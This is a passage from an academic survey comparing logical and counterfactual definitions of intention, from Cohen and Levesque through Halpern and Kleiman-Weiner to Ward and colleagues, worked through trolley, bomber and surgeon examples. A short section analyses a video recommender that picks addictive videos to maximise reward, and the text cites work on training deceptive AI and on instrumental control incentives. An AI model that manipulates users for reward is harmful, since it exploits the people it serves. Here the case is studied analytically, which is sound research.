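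Two patients could have the same beliefs and goals on Monday morning, and that afternoon a friend could tell only one of them about the injection. According to the definition, only the patient who wasn't told intended the pain that morning. A modeller can therefore change the verdict on what a patient intends now by adding a later conversation to the story.

Cohen and Levesque claimed only that agents need not intend *all* the side effects they foresee. Their logic blocks the general rule that whoever intends *p* and believes that *p* implies *q* must also intend *q*. The case of the patient who hears about the injection is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the rule. But her case doesn't show that the definition gives the right answer about the other patient.

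The test also has a problem with means. Suppose the patient thinks she can reach the dentist only by bus. In the logic, "I will get the filling only if I take the bus" has the same form as "I will get the filling only if it hurts". If she then hears that a neighbour may be able to drive her, she stops assuming she will take the bus, although she may still take it. By the test that classified the pain as unintended, she did not intend to take the bus either, even though the bus ride was her means and people intend their means.

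Cohen and Levesque's full definition adds a third permitted reason for dropping a goal, which can differ from case to case. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the wall, but drops the plan when another student opens the door. With this addition, taking the bus can be a persistent goal that the patient may drop if she finds another way to get to the dentist. But a modeller could just as well let her drop the pain as a goal if she learns that the filling may not hurt, and then the pain is a persistent goal too.

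The logic cannot express that she takes the bus *for the sake of* the filling and puts up with the pain *in spite of* wanting to avoid it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner complain that it lacks both utilities and counterfactuals.

### Changing the logic

Other logicians have tried to block the argument about pain at an earlier step. Sadek requires only that the chosen worlds *overlap* with those the agent thinks possible. The patient's chosen worlds can then include one with a painless filling, even though she is sure the filling will hurt, so step 3 no longer follows. She still cannot have a goal that contradicts one of her beliefs.

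Su and colleagues replaced the single set of chosen worlds with a more flexible structure. In their logic, people never have to intend the side effects of what they intend. The drawback is that someone who prefers two things together may not prefer each separately.

Rao and Georgeff leave intention undefined. They give belief, goals and intention separate sets of worlds, then consider principles to connect them, such as that whatever an agent intends is also one of its goals. The patient's intention worlds can include a painless filling even if her belief worlds don't. This avoids the package deal, but only because the modeller is free to decide what the patient intends, so a match with intuition is no evidence that the theory distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects.

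### Singh's objections

In 1992, Singh published a critique of Cohen and Levesque's theory that did not depend on side effects. Creel and colleagues summarise three objections.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a theorem links persistent goals to what eventually happens. They assume that no agent keeps a goal forever, and that an agent can drop a persistent goal only if it believes that the goal has come true or never will. If the agent never comes to believe that the goal won't come true, and is always right when it believes that it has, then the goal must eventually come true. But nothing in this argument requires the agent to act. If someone has a persistent goal that a decayed tooth will heal, and meets the other conditions, the theorem implies that the tooth will heal even if she does nothing about it.

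The theorem doesn't mean that wishing works, because if the tooth never heals, one of the conditions must have failed. She may have given up hope, or wrongly thought that it had healed. Still, a theory of commitment should explain how commitments lead to results through action, and this theorem leaves action out.

Another objection is that the definition implies an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true. Someone who has just knocked on a door believes she has just knocked, so she cannot have the persistent goal of having just knocked, and her second knock cannot be intentional.

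Singh also objected that, under this definition, agents cannot pursue several intentions at once unless they know in advance how the steps will fit together. The definition requires the agent to believe, just before starting, that it is about to perform the whole sequence. Someone who plans to see the dentist and post a letter, but has not decided when to stop at the postbox, fails this test even if she does both.

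Creel and colleagues propose a repair that ties each intended action to an expected outcome, *s*:

WeakIntend(*a*) = ∃*s* PGoal(Done(*a*; *s*?))

Intend(*a*) = ∃*s* [PGoal(Done(*a*; *s*?)) ∧ Bel(Happens(*a*; *s*?))]

A weak intention is a commitment to do *a* and thereby bring about *s*. A full intention adds the belief that this is about to happen. People can have many weak intentions without a complete plan, which resolves the dentist and letter examples. To handle the tooth that heals by itself, Creel and colleagues assume that an agent will eventually form a full intention to achieve its goal unless it comes to believe the goal is impossible. This in turn assumes that such an agent will always find a plan it is certain will work.

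Creel and colleagues answer the problem of repeated actions by describing the actions in finer detail. A lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke, and someone who rings an alarm twice intends the second ring to warn whoever is in earshot by then. This is plausible, but it saves the definition partly by changing the model of the example. It also means that nobody can intend an action purely for its own sake, which they accept. A dancer who repeats a step because she enjoys it seems like a counterexample, though a defender could say that her expected outcome is having danced the step again.

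They also admit that some of the side-effect problem remains in their version, as does logical omniscience, meaning that agents in the logic believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

Others have also used examples to correct the definition. Sadek and Bretier considered a stronger definition, in which an agent is committed to doing everything it can to achieve its goal. Critics replied that someone who intends to go to Paris would then have to steal a car if a train strike left no other way to get there.

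### A design for programs or a theory of people

How much these failures matter depends on what the theory is for. Cohen and Levesque wrote that their principles "provide specifications for artificial agents, and approximate a theory of human action". A specification can succeed if programs built to it work well, even if nobody thinks the way it describes, but a theory of human action has to be approximately true of people.

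In his 2005 thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, the basis for a later paper of the same name, Creel adopts only the first standard. He argues that the theory was meant as a design specification, so it doesn't matter whether it models human mental states. As evidence of the theory's success, he cites its use in industrial robotics and in STEAM, a system for teams of software agents.

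Some of Singh's objections count even by this standard, because a robot that cannot intend to knock twice is badly designed. It is less clear whether the dentist example counts. If a program treated the pain as Bratman says people treat what they intend, it might look for ways to make the drill hurt and refuse the injection because it conflicts with that goal. But if the program planned only for the goals its programmer had entered, labelling the pain "intended" would not change what it did. As a description of people, the verdict that the patient intends the pain is wrong in most cases.

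Singh applies both standards to a similar problem. In *Intentions*, he imagines someone who intends to have an operation that necessarily involves a day in hospital, but does not intend to spend that day there. His formal theory cannot separate intending the operation from intending the day in hospital. He accepts this for designing and analysing artificial agents, because the same actions would fulfil both intentions, so an outside observer could not tell them apart. But he calls it a shortcoming when the aim is to clarify our intuitions about intention, which he says are often unclear or contradictory.

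He also leaves persistence out of his definition. He argues that how long an agent should stick to an intention depends on costs and benefits, and he doubts that a logic without quantities could determine it.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown's remark about "the road to hell" is a pun on the proverb about good intentions, but other parts of their textbook, *Multiagent Systems* (2009), suggest why they might have been wary. They show that a few axioms exactly capture a standard model of knowledge, and they present a theorem that three quite different descriptions of how to revise beliefs are equivalent. Logicians of intention disagree about more basic matters. For Cohen and Levesque, agents have as goals whatever they believe, while Rao and Georgeff propose something close to the reverse, that agents believe they can achieve whatever goals they have.

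In the same year, Shoham (2009), in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective*, proposed a different approach, which the summary of a later research grant on the grant-listing website Grantome calls "a computational point of view". Shoham's approach involves a planner and two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions. The intentions are records of what the planner has decided to do. The theory concerns how to keep the two databases consistent as new information arrives.

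Later work on this approach separates beliefs that depend on the agent's intentions from those that do not. The patient's belief that she will be in pain on Tuesday depends on her plan to go to the dentist, while her belief that the dentist opens at nine does not. If she learns about the injection, she can change her belief about the pain and keep the appointment. The pain need not appear in the database of intentions, because she never planned it.

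A natural test of such a theory is whether the records stay consistent and help the planner, rather than whether the theory matches what people say about patients and bombers. But "intended" then means little more than "recorded by the planner", which is easy to check in a program that keeps such records. The trolley driver kept none, so to say what he intended, one still has to work out his purpose in steering onto the side track.

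## Intention as what the act was done for: Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the driver's purpose by asking which outcomes would have left him no reason to steer onto the side track if those outcomes had been certain whatever he did. Ward and colleagues build on this rough idea and give the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow without her, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow.

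*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this test from Ward and colleagues and applies it to algorithm design. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the idea to define intending an action, intending to affect a variable, and intending to bring about a particular outcome. All three definitions depend on the agent's epistemic state. Below, EU(*a*) is the expected utility of doing *a*, calculated from the agent's own probabilities and utilities.

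### Intending an action

An agent intended an action *a* if three conditions hold:

1. The agent did *a*.
2. The agent had at least two actions to choose from.
3. EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a′*) for every available action *a′*.

In words, the agent had a choice and did something he judged at least as good as anything else he could have done.

Condition 2 excludes an epileptic seizure, because the person could not have done otherwise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also apply it to an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber is roped to a companion who has lost his footing, and the climber knows that he can save himself by letting go of the rope. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Letting go may well have had the highest expected utility for him, so condition 3 does not exclude it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that by the time he let go he had no alternative, so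 condition 2 is not met.

This is the right answer, but the modeller has to know already that the climber lost control. The verdict also depends on the modeller when someone acts with a gun to his head. If the modeller counts refusing and being shot as an available action, the person intended what he did. Otherwise, he did not.

### Intending to affect something

One of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples shows why the rough idea is too simple. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, going to jail is worth −200, and he doesn't care about Sibella.

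The example does not give the probability of jail, but Louis can't be certain of it, because planting the bomb would then be worth 100 − 200, which is less than the 0 he gets for doing nothing. If the chance of jail is one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, so Louis would not plant the bomb. If Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he would plant it. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies but not whether Sibella does, as one would expect.

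Now suppose that Louis wants both of them dead, and each death is worth 50 to him.

| Deaths that will happen anyway | Plant the bomb | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 + 50 − 20 = 80 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 80 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 80 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 100 |

Louis would plant the bomb to kill Sibella even if Rufus were going to die anyway, and vice versa. The rough idea therefore implies that he intends neither death, although he plainly intends both.

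The example works only if the expected loss from jail is below 50, so the chance of jail must be below one in four. If the expected loss were 60, planting the bomb would be worth 40. Doing nothing would be worth 50 if either death were guaranteed, so Louis would then stay at home, and the rough idea would correctly imply that he intends each death.

To handle the cases where it fails, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow several outcomes to be guaranteed at once. Let *O* be the variable or variables in question, such as whether Rufus dies. An agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if there is a set of variables *O′*, which includes *O* and possibly others, such that

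(a) EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*; *O′* as under *a*) for some *a′* in REF(*a*), and

(b) no smaller set contained in *O′* also satisfies (a).

REF(*a*) is the *reference set*, the alternative actions with which the modeller compares *a*. "*O′* as under *a*" means that an intervention gives each variable in *O′* the value it would have had if the agent had done *a*. So clause (a) requires that some alternative becomes at least as good as *a* once the intervention sets those values. Clause (b) requires that no proper subset of *O′* satisfies clause (a).

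When Louis wants both people dead, *O′* contains both deaths, and he intends to affect each of them. When he wants only Rufus dead, a guarantee of both deaths would also remove his reason to plant the bomb, but only because it guarantees Rufus's death. Without clause (b), Sibella's death would count as something he intended to affect.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restates clause (b) so that one checks only the smaller sets that still contain *O*. If *O* is Sibella's death, this skips the set containing only Rufus's death, which is the one that shows hers to be superfluous. Under Ashton's wording, Louis would then intend to affect whether Sibella dies even when he doesn't care about her.

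The inequality in clause (a) also matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 conference version required the alternative to become strictly better than *a*, while the full version requires it only to become at least as good. Suppose someone can save five people by pressing a button, with no downside for herself or anyone else. If the five were safe anyway, pressing the button and leaving it alone would be equally good. She therefore intends to affect whether the five live under the full version but not under the 2018 version, even though she has no other reason to press the button.

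### Intending one result rather than another

An agent can intend to affect a variable without wanting the value it takes. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a patient has lung cancer, and the doctor believes the only hope is to remove part of the lung. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The variable *O* is 1 if the patient is cured and 0 if he dies.

Suppose the doctor values a cure at 10 and a death at 0, gives the operation a 40% chance of success, and counts the trouble of operating as −1. Operating is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Not operating is worth 0, because the patient would certainly die. Now let *O* take the value it would have had under the operation. The patient then recovers without the operation whenever it would have worked, and dies otherwise. Not operating is now worth 4, so the doctor no longer has a reason to operate. He therefore intended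 to affect *O*. But *O* turned out to be 0, and nobody would say he intended the patient to die.

So a further definition is needed. An agent intends to bring about *O* = *o* by doing *a* if

(a) the agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a*,

(b) the agent thinks it possible that *a* will lead to *O* = *o*, and

(c) EU(*O* = *o*) ≥ EU(*O* = *o\**) for every value *o\** that the agent thinks *a* might lead to.

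Here EU(*O* = *o*) is the expected utility when an intervention sets *O* to *o*. The cure meets all three conditions, but the death fails (c). The doctor therefore intended to cure the patient, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think "hopes" would often be the more natural word for an outcome this uncertain.

Clause (b) excludes wishes. Suppose *O* had a third value, in which the patient leaves hospital cured and twenty years younger. The doctor would like that best, but he doesn't believe the operation could achieve it, so he doesn't intend it.

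None of the clauses requires the intended outcome to happen. Ashton points out that this fits a legal system that punishes failed attempts.

### The trolley, a bomber and a plane

In the basic trolley case, with a utility of −1 per death, pulling the lever has the higher expected utility, so it is an intended action. The agent intends to affect whether the five die, because he would leave the lever alone if they were safe anyway. If both outcomes were guaranteed, the five alive and the man dead, the two actions would be equal at −1, which satisfies clause (a). But guaranteeing the five's survival satisfies clause (a) by itself, so clause (b) excludes the man's death.

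The remaining definition adds nothing here, because the agent is sure that pulling the lever will save the five. Their survival is the only value to consider, and he intends to bring it about.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider a man on the side track who is planning to blow up ten other people. If the agent pulls the lever, only the bomber dies, which is worth −1. If the agent does nothing, fifteen people die.

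| Outcome that will happen anyway | Value of not pulling |
|---|---|
| None | −15 |
| The five live | −10 |
| The bomber dies | −6 |
| The five live and the bomber dies | −1 |

Only the last row is as good as pulling the lever, so the agent intends both to save the five and to kill the bomber. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this the desired result, but it depends on the tie between the last row and pulling the lever. Under the strict inequality in the conference version, the bomber's death would be a side effect unless pulling the lever itself slightly reduced utility.

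The definition covers means as well as ends, so a death can be intended without being an end. Ashton works through a legal example in which the owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on the plane will die. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, and going shopping instead is worth 1. Ashton gives the deaths an unspecified negative value. If that value is −50, planting the bomb is worth 50.

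- If the payout were guaranteed, going shopping would be worth 101.
- If the explosion were guaranteed, going shopping would be worth 100 − 50 + 1 = 51, because an explosion brings both the payout and the deaths.
- If only the deaths were guaranteed, going shopping would be worth 1 − 50 = −49.

The owner intends the payout and the explosion, and the deaths are a side effect. The explosion counts as intended even though he doesn't want it for its own sake, because a guaranteed explosion would get him the money.

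Ashton objects that these calculations require utilities for situations that make no sense. For example, they require a value for the owner receiving a payout without an explosion, though he knows that the insurer will not pay for an undamaged plane. A modeller can reasonably assign that value, since the money would buy the same things however he got it. But some outcomes have value only if they come about in a certain way. Suppose finishing a marathon is worth 10 to a runner, less 3 for the effort, but worth nothing if a car drops her at the finishing line. If the finish were guaranteed, she would get 0 by staying at home and 7 by running, so by the definition she does not intend to finish. A modeller could replace the variable with "finishes on foot", but would then have to decide how much she would value finishing on foot without running.

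### The uncle on the road

In 1966, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example that has been a problem for many theories of intention. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, a man, again called Louis, wants to kill his uncle and is driving to his uncle's house to do it. He gets so agitated thinking about the plan that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he does not seem to have done what he intended.

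The definition of an intended action gives this answer because of what Louis believed. Suppose his uncle's death is worth 100 to him, running someone over is worth −50, and he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the pedestrian is his uncle. Running the pedestrian over is worth 0.001 × 100 − 50 = −49.9, and not doing so is worth 0. Condition 3 fails, so he did not intend to run the pedestrian over. Ward and colleagues draw the example as two causal models. The uncle and the pedestrian are the same person in the objective model but different people in Louis's subjective model, which determines what he intended.

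Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner infer that Louis did not intend his uncle's death either. This inference needs clause (b) of intending to affect, because the definitions of intended outcomes do not require the action itself to be intended. Avoiding the pedestrian was better than running him over even with nothing guaranteed. The empty set of variables therefore satisfies clause (a), and since every other set contains the empty set, no other set is minimal. In general, if some action in the reference set is at least as good as what the agent did, the agent intended no outcome by doing it.

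This solution relies on Louis's ignorance, though, which may not be what makes the killing an accident. Suppose he recognises his uncle in the road just before agitation makes him lose control. Running his uncle over now has a higher expected utility than avoiding him, so condition 3 holds. But if Louis did lose control, the killing was still an accident. To get that verdict, the modeller has to say that Louis had no alternative, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner said of the climber.

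### Acting against one's own better judgement

Condition 3 also excludes some actions that are not accidents, such as those done from weakness of will, when people do what they themselves consider worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives an example from J. L. Austin, who takes two segments of ice cream at a college dinner where there is one for each person. He may be going against his principles, but he does not snatch or lose control. He writes that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

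Suppose the extra ice cream is worth 3 to Austin and depriving a colleague of it is worth −5. Taking the second segment is then worth −2 and leaving it is worth 0, so the definition implies that he did not intend to take it. The argument about the empty set implies that he did not intend any outcome by taking it either, not even having more ice cream. Both verdicts are clearly wrong. Davidson's definition of a weak-willed action requires that the agent do it intentionally.

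Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could answer that they assume agents who maximise expected utility, so weak-willed people are outside the theory's scope. That would exclude most people some of the time. They concede that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule, and suggest trying others, such as choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. But a weak-willed person breaks whichever rule he accepts, so the same problem would arise under a different rule. They also cannot treat condition 3 as merely sufficient for an intended action, because their solution to the uncle case needs it to be necessary.

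A more promising answer depends on what utilities are. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015) contrasts two views. On the behaviouristic view, utilities merely represent an agent's preferences. If choices reveal preferences, Austin showed that he preferred two segments by taking them, so taking them had the higher utility and he intended it. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held a similar view about value judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare thought that people always do what they think they ought to do if they are able to, which makes true weakness of will impossible.

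This deals with the ice cream case but gets the uncle case wrong. If whatever people do reveals what they prefer, then Louis preferred to run over the pedestrian. To avoid that conclusion, we would have to exclude movements that were not choices, but this requires the distinction between intended actions and accidents that the definition was supposed to supply.

On the mentalistic view, utilities are psychologically real, so they could measure how strongly Austin wants something when he acts, which may differ from how good he judges it to be. He thinks it would be better to leave the second segment, but he wants more strongly to take it, so taking it has the higher utility. Louis has no wish to hit a stranger, so the verdict about him stays the same.

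Davidson's account of weakness of will offers some support for this answer. Condition 3 resembles his principle that people who act intentionally do what they most want to do among the things they believe they are free to do. He also held that people most want to do what they judge better. Someone who accepts both principles seems unable to explain what Austin did. Davidson responded by distinguishing judging something better "all things considered" from judging it better outright. Austin could judge against the ice cream all things considered without judging against it outright.

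So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can answer the objection if utilities stand for the strength of desire at the moment of action. A modeller then can't take Austin's utilities from the principles he professes. The modeller also needs some evidence of what Austin wanted besides the fact that he took the ice cream, or the answer becomes the behaviouristic one.

### Comparison with what people say

A very similar definition has done well in a comparison with people's judgements. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) give it in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, using *influence diagrams*, causal graphs with separate nodes for decisions, states of the world and utilities. They begin with the agent's best plan and the best result the agent can foresee from it. The agent intends a smallest set of nodes in that result whose removal from the diagram would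 change the best plan. The 2018 definition holds outcomes fixed instead of removing them, and allows a narrower set of alternatives. The two definitions give the same answers on the standard examples.

In the earlier definition, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues pick the best foreseen result by multiplying each result's utility by its probability and taking the largest product. If all the utilities are negative, this favours unlikely results, so adding the same number to every utility can change which result the agent "foresees", even though it doesn't change which plan has the highest expected utility. This oddity doesn't affect their experiment, in which each action has only one possible result.

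In the experiment, 100 people recruited online read about Hank, who throws a switch and sends a trolley from the main track onto a side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. All 11 combinations had a single person on at least one track. Participants answered yes or no to whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it "in order to kill" whoever was on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill whoever was on the main track. They also rated on a slider whether he believed all lives should be valued equally or only those of loved ones.

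Killing the people on the side track never helps to save those on the main track, so if Hank values every life, their deaths are always a side effect. But participants were not told what he values and had to infer it from what he did. If he diverts the trolley from one stranger onto five, for example, he may well have wanted someone dead.

The model makes the same kind of inference, starting with probabilities for what Hank might want. In the version that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report, he has a 10% chance of wanting as many deaths as possible. Otherwise, there is a 5% chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. There is also a 55% chance that he puts loved ones first, in which case his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. The model discards every version of Hank who would not have thrown the switch and calculates what the others intended. To predict judgements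 of permissibility, it gives a weight of 0.8 to whether Hank intended harm and 0.2 to the difference between lives saved and lost.

In all 11 combinations, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill. They were most likely to say he acted to kill when throwing the switch killed at least as many people as it saved, or when his brother was on the side track. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

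This very close fit mainly supports the model's account of how people infer desires. It is weaker evidence for the definition of intention, because on these tracks Hank intends a death exactly when he wants it. A much cruder definition, on which people intend whatever they want and bring about, would therefore make the same predictions. Testing what is distinctive about the definition requires cases in which an agent has no wish to cause harm but needs it as a means.

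The loop track, where hitting the man stops the trolley, is such a case. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model implies that the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. They compared this only with an earlier finding that people consider throwing the switch less permissible on the loop than on the ordinary side track. An intention to hit the man could explain that finding, but so could other differences between the cases. The finding also does not show whether people distinguish intending to hit the man from intending to kill him.

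They also devised a trolley case to test intentions that span several actions. One person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Someone who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but if she also throws the second, nobody dies. The model evaluates the whole plan, so it implies that someone who plans to throw both switches intends to save all six. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expected people to find the first throw permissible, but gave no survey results to test this hypothesis.

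## Revising the definition: Ward and colleagues, and Ashton's requirements from law

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify an intended outcome in two stages. They first find the variables the agent intended to affect, then pick the best value the agent thought its action might give each one. Ward and colleagues keep most of the first stage but object that the second can pick an outcome the agent has no power over.

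### The user who falls asleep

Their example is a program that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which earns the program a high reward. The program's recommendations don't affect who falls asleep.

In an invented example of what goes wrong, one user in ten falls asleep. Half of the others like comedy and half like drama, and they watch a video only if it suits their taste or is addictive. The program earns 1 when a user watches a video awake, 5 when a user sleeps through it, and 0 when a user switches it off.

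| User | Share | Always addictive | Always comedy | Always drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, likes comedy | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Awake, likes drama | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asleep | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected reward | | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The program recommends addictive videos. If viewing were guaranteed to go as it does with those videos, always recommending comedy would also earn 1.4, so the program intends to affect viewing. With addictive videos, a user either watches awake (worth 1) or sleeps (worth 5). The earlier definition counts only the better result as intended. It therefore implies that the program intends users to fall asleep, which the program cannot influence, and does not intend them to watch awake, which is its only reason for choosing addictive videos.

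The second mistake can arise even when no outcome is beyond the agent's control. Under the earlier definition, an athlete who trains in the hope of winning any medal would intend only to win gold. According to Ashton, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that it is extreme to require the best possible outcome when a lesser one would have been enough.

The earlier definition gets the example right if the modeller gives sleeping and watching awake separate variables, instead of treating them as two values of one variable. A guarantee about watching awake is then enough to make comedy as good as addictive videos, so sleeping is superfluous. A defender of the definition could therefore blame the model. But the modeller must notice which results the program can influence and choose the variables accordingly, whereas Ward and colleagues build that check into the definition.

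### Guarantees that hold only in some settings

They call a complete specification of the background facts a *setting*. Once the agent has chosen what to do, the setting determines everything else. Each type of user in the table is a setting.

They also compare policies instead of single actions. A policy is a rule that gives a decision for each thing the agent might observe. The program can infer tastes from past viewing, so one of its policies is to show comedy to people who like comedy and drama to people who like drama.

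An ordinary intervention on viewing would fix it for every user. A *contextual intervention* fixes a variable in chosen settings and leaves its usual equation in place in the others. With this tool, Ward and colleagues define what it is for an agent with policy π to *intentionally cause* the outcome of a variable *O* in a setting *e*. In the notation used for the earlier definition, there must be a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and a set of settings for each variable in *Y*, such that

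(1) *e* is one of the settings for *O*,

(2) EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; *Y* as under π in those settings) for some policy π′ in REF(π), and

(3) no smaller set of variables or settings satisfies (2).

As in the earlier definition, *Y* can contain several variables, because an agent may have several reasons for acting.

We can apply the definition to the recommender by comparing addictive videos with always recommending comedy. Comedy earns 0.45 less, entirely because of awake users who like drama. If those users were guaranteed to watch, comedy would earn 1.4, the same as addictive videos. A guarantee for anyone else would be unnecessary, so clause (3) excludes it. The program therefore intentionally causes people who like drama to watch. A comparison with always recommending drama gives the same result for people who like comedy. Sleeping users behave the same way under every policy, so no smallest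 set includes them, and the program does not intentionally cause their viewing.

The policy of matching videos to tastes also earns 1.4. No guarantee is needed to explain why the program chose addictive videos over that policy, so the comparison reveals no intention. This is not a problem, because clause (2) needs only one suitable alternative, provided that clause (3) tests the smaller sets against that same alternative. But if the modeller put only the matching policy in the reference set, the program would not intend anyone to watch.

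The new definition also handles the doctor whose patient dies in a risky operation, without a separate clause about the best value. In the settings where the operation fails, the patient would also have died without it. Guaranteeing death in those settings would therefore not make leaving the patient alone a better choice, so under the definition the doctor did not intentionally cause the death.

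### The spy and the minefields

Ward and colleagues' other main example is a spy in an enemy navy who wants to send submarines into a minefield. The minefield may lie to the east or the west. The spy knows where it is and signals that direction. Sometimes the signal does not arrive, and the submarines go in a random direction.

Suppose the minefield is equally likely to be in the east or the west, the signal arrives 80% of the time, and a submarine in the minefield is worth 1 to the spy. Signalling the true direction is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Always signalling east is worth 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The difference of 0.4 comes from the settings where the minefield is in the west and the signal arrives, so in those settings the spy intentionally causes the submarines to go west. By the same reasoning, the spy intentionally causes them to go east when the minefield is there and the signal arrives.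 If the signal is lost and the submarines enter the minefield by chance, the spy gets the desired result without intentionally causing it.

The earlier definition gives poor results for this model. Under it, the spy intends both to send the submarines east and to send them west, wherever the mines are, because the two are equally good on average. If the minefield were in the east 60% of the time, the spy would intend only east, even on a day when the mines were in the west and the spy signalled west. A modeller could again fix this by using a better variable, such as whether the submarines reach the minefield.

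Requiring the smallest set of settings has a drawback, however. A surgeon, for example, cannot tell whether a patient has a common tumour (90%) or a rare one (10%), but the same operation cures both. The cure is worth 10 and the trouble of operating is −2, so operating is worth 8. Not operating is worth 0, because the patient would die. If patients with the common tumour were guaranteed a cure even without the operation, not operating would be worth 9, which is more than 8. The smallest set therefore leaves out the rare tumour, which would contribute only 1 by itself.

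The definition therefore implies that the surgeon intentionally cures a patient with the common tumour but not one with the rare tumour, although the surgeon does the same thing for the same reason in both cases. If operating were no trouble, it would be worth 10. Both guarantees would then be necessary and both cures would be intentional, even though the surgeon's beliefs about the tumours and the value of a cure would be the same as before. A milder clause could avoid this by keeping every setting in which the guarantee makes the alternative better.

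### What the theorems establish

Ward and colleagues support their definition with theorems as well as examples. They prove, for example, that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. Roughly, this means the outcome occurs and a different decision would have prevented it, perhaps with some other facts held as they were. The proof relies on clause (3). If the alternative would have led to the same outcome in some setting, a guarantee there would be unnecessary, so the smallest set would leave that setting out.

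They draw a stronger conclusion from this theorem, that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy. That conclusion holds for the sleeping user but not in general.

In this example, Ben has a switch that turns on his music and shuts his windows. The music is worth 10 to him, and waking the neighbours is worth −20. They sleep whether or not he presses it, because the music can't wake them through closed windows, so pressing is worth 10 to him. The table shows what not pressing is worth if certain results are guaranteed anyway.

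| Guaranteed result | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The music plays | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| The neighbours sleep | 0 |
| The music plays and the neighbours sleep | 10 |

Not pressing is as good as pressing only when both guarantees are in place. By the definition, Ben intentionally causes the neighbours to sleep, although they would have slept whatever he did. The verdict is not absurd, since he would not want a switch that left the windows open. The theorem about actual causes still holds, because if the music had been playing anyway, not pressing would have woken them. But the stronger conclusion fails, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome it could not have changed if one effect of its decision threatens that outcome and another protects it.

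By another theorem, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the outcome's variable lies on a path of arrows in the causal diagram from the agent's decision to its utility. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. Arrows run from his decision to the insurance payment and on to his utility. Another arrow runs from his decision to the car, but none leads from the car to his utility. The diagram alone therefore shows that he did not intend to destroy the car.

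This shortcut works only if Bob is indifferent to the car. If he is even slightly sorry about it, the modeller has to add an arrow from the car to his utility, and the car then lies on a suitable path. Likewise, the man's death on the side track lies on such a path for any agent who minds it. To classify these outcomes as side effects, the modeller has to calculate from the definition.

Ward and colleagues also prove the converse that, for any diagram with such a path through a variable, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent intentionally cause an outcome of that variable. The diagram alone therefore cannot rule out intention for any variable on the path, though the agent need not intend everything on it.

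The same paths mark what Tom Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has when controlling a variable would affect how well it does. Ward and colleagues take this as a key result and conclude that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals, the goals an agent pursues as means. That conclusion goes further than the proof, because two concepts can pass the same test on diagrams and still lead to different verdicts once the numbers are filled in.

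Such theorems have a clear advantage over examples because they hold in every model that meets their assumptions (chiefly that the background factors are independent), so a modeller cannot get the result by choosing convenient variables. But a theorem supports a definition only if intention ought to have the property it establishes. The reason for requiring that the agent's decision cause any intended outcome is that it seems wrong to say people intend what they think they can't affect. This is an intuition too, though about a general principle instead of a case, and it is probably more widely shared than any verdict about trolleys.

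Many other definitions also satisfy the theorems. A much cruder one would count an outcome as intended if the agent's decision actually caused it and it lies on a path to the agent's utility. Both theorems hold trivially for this definition, and so does the converse. But under it, anyone who diverts the trolley and regrets the man's death on the side track would have intended that death. We therefore still need the verdict about the trolley, or some further principle about side effects, to prefer Ward and colleagues' definition.

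### Seven requirements from criminal law

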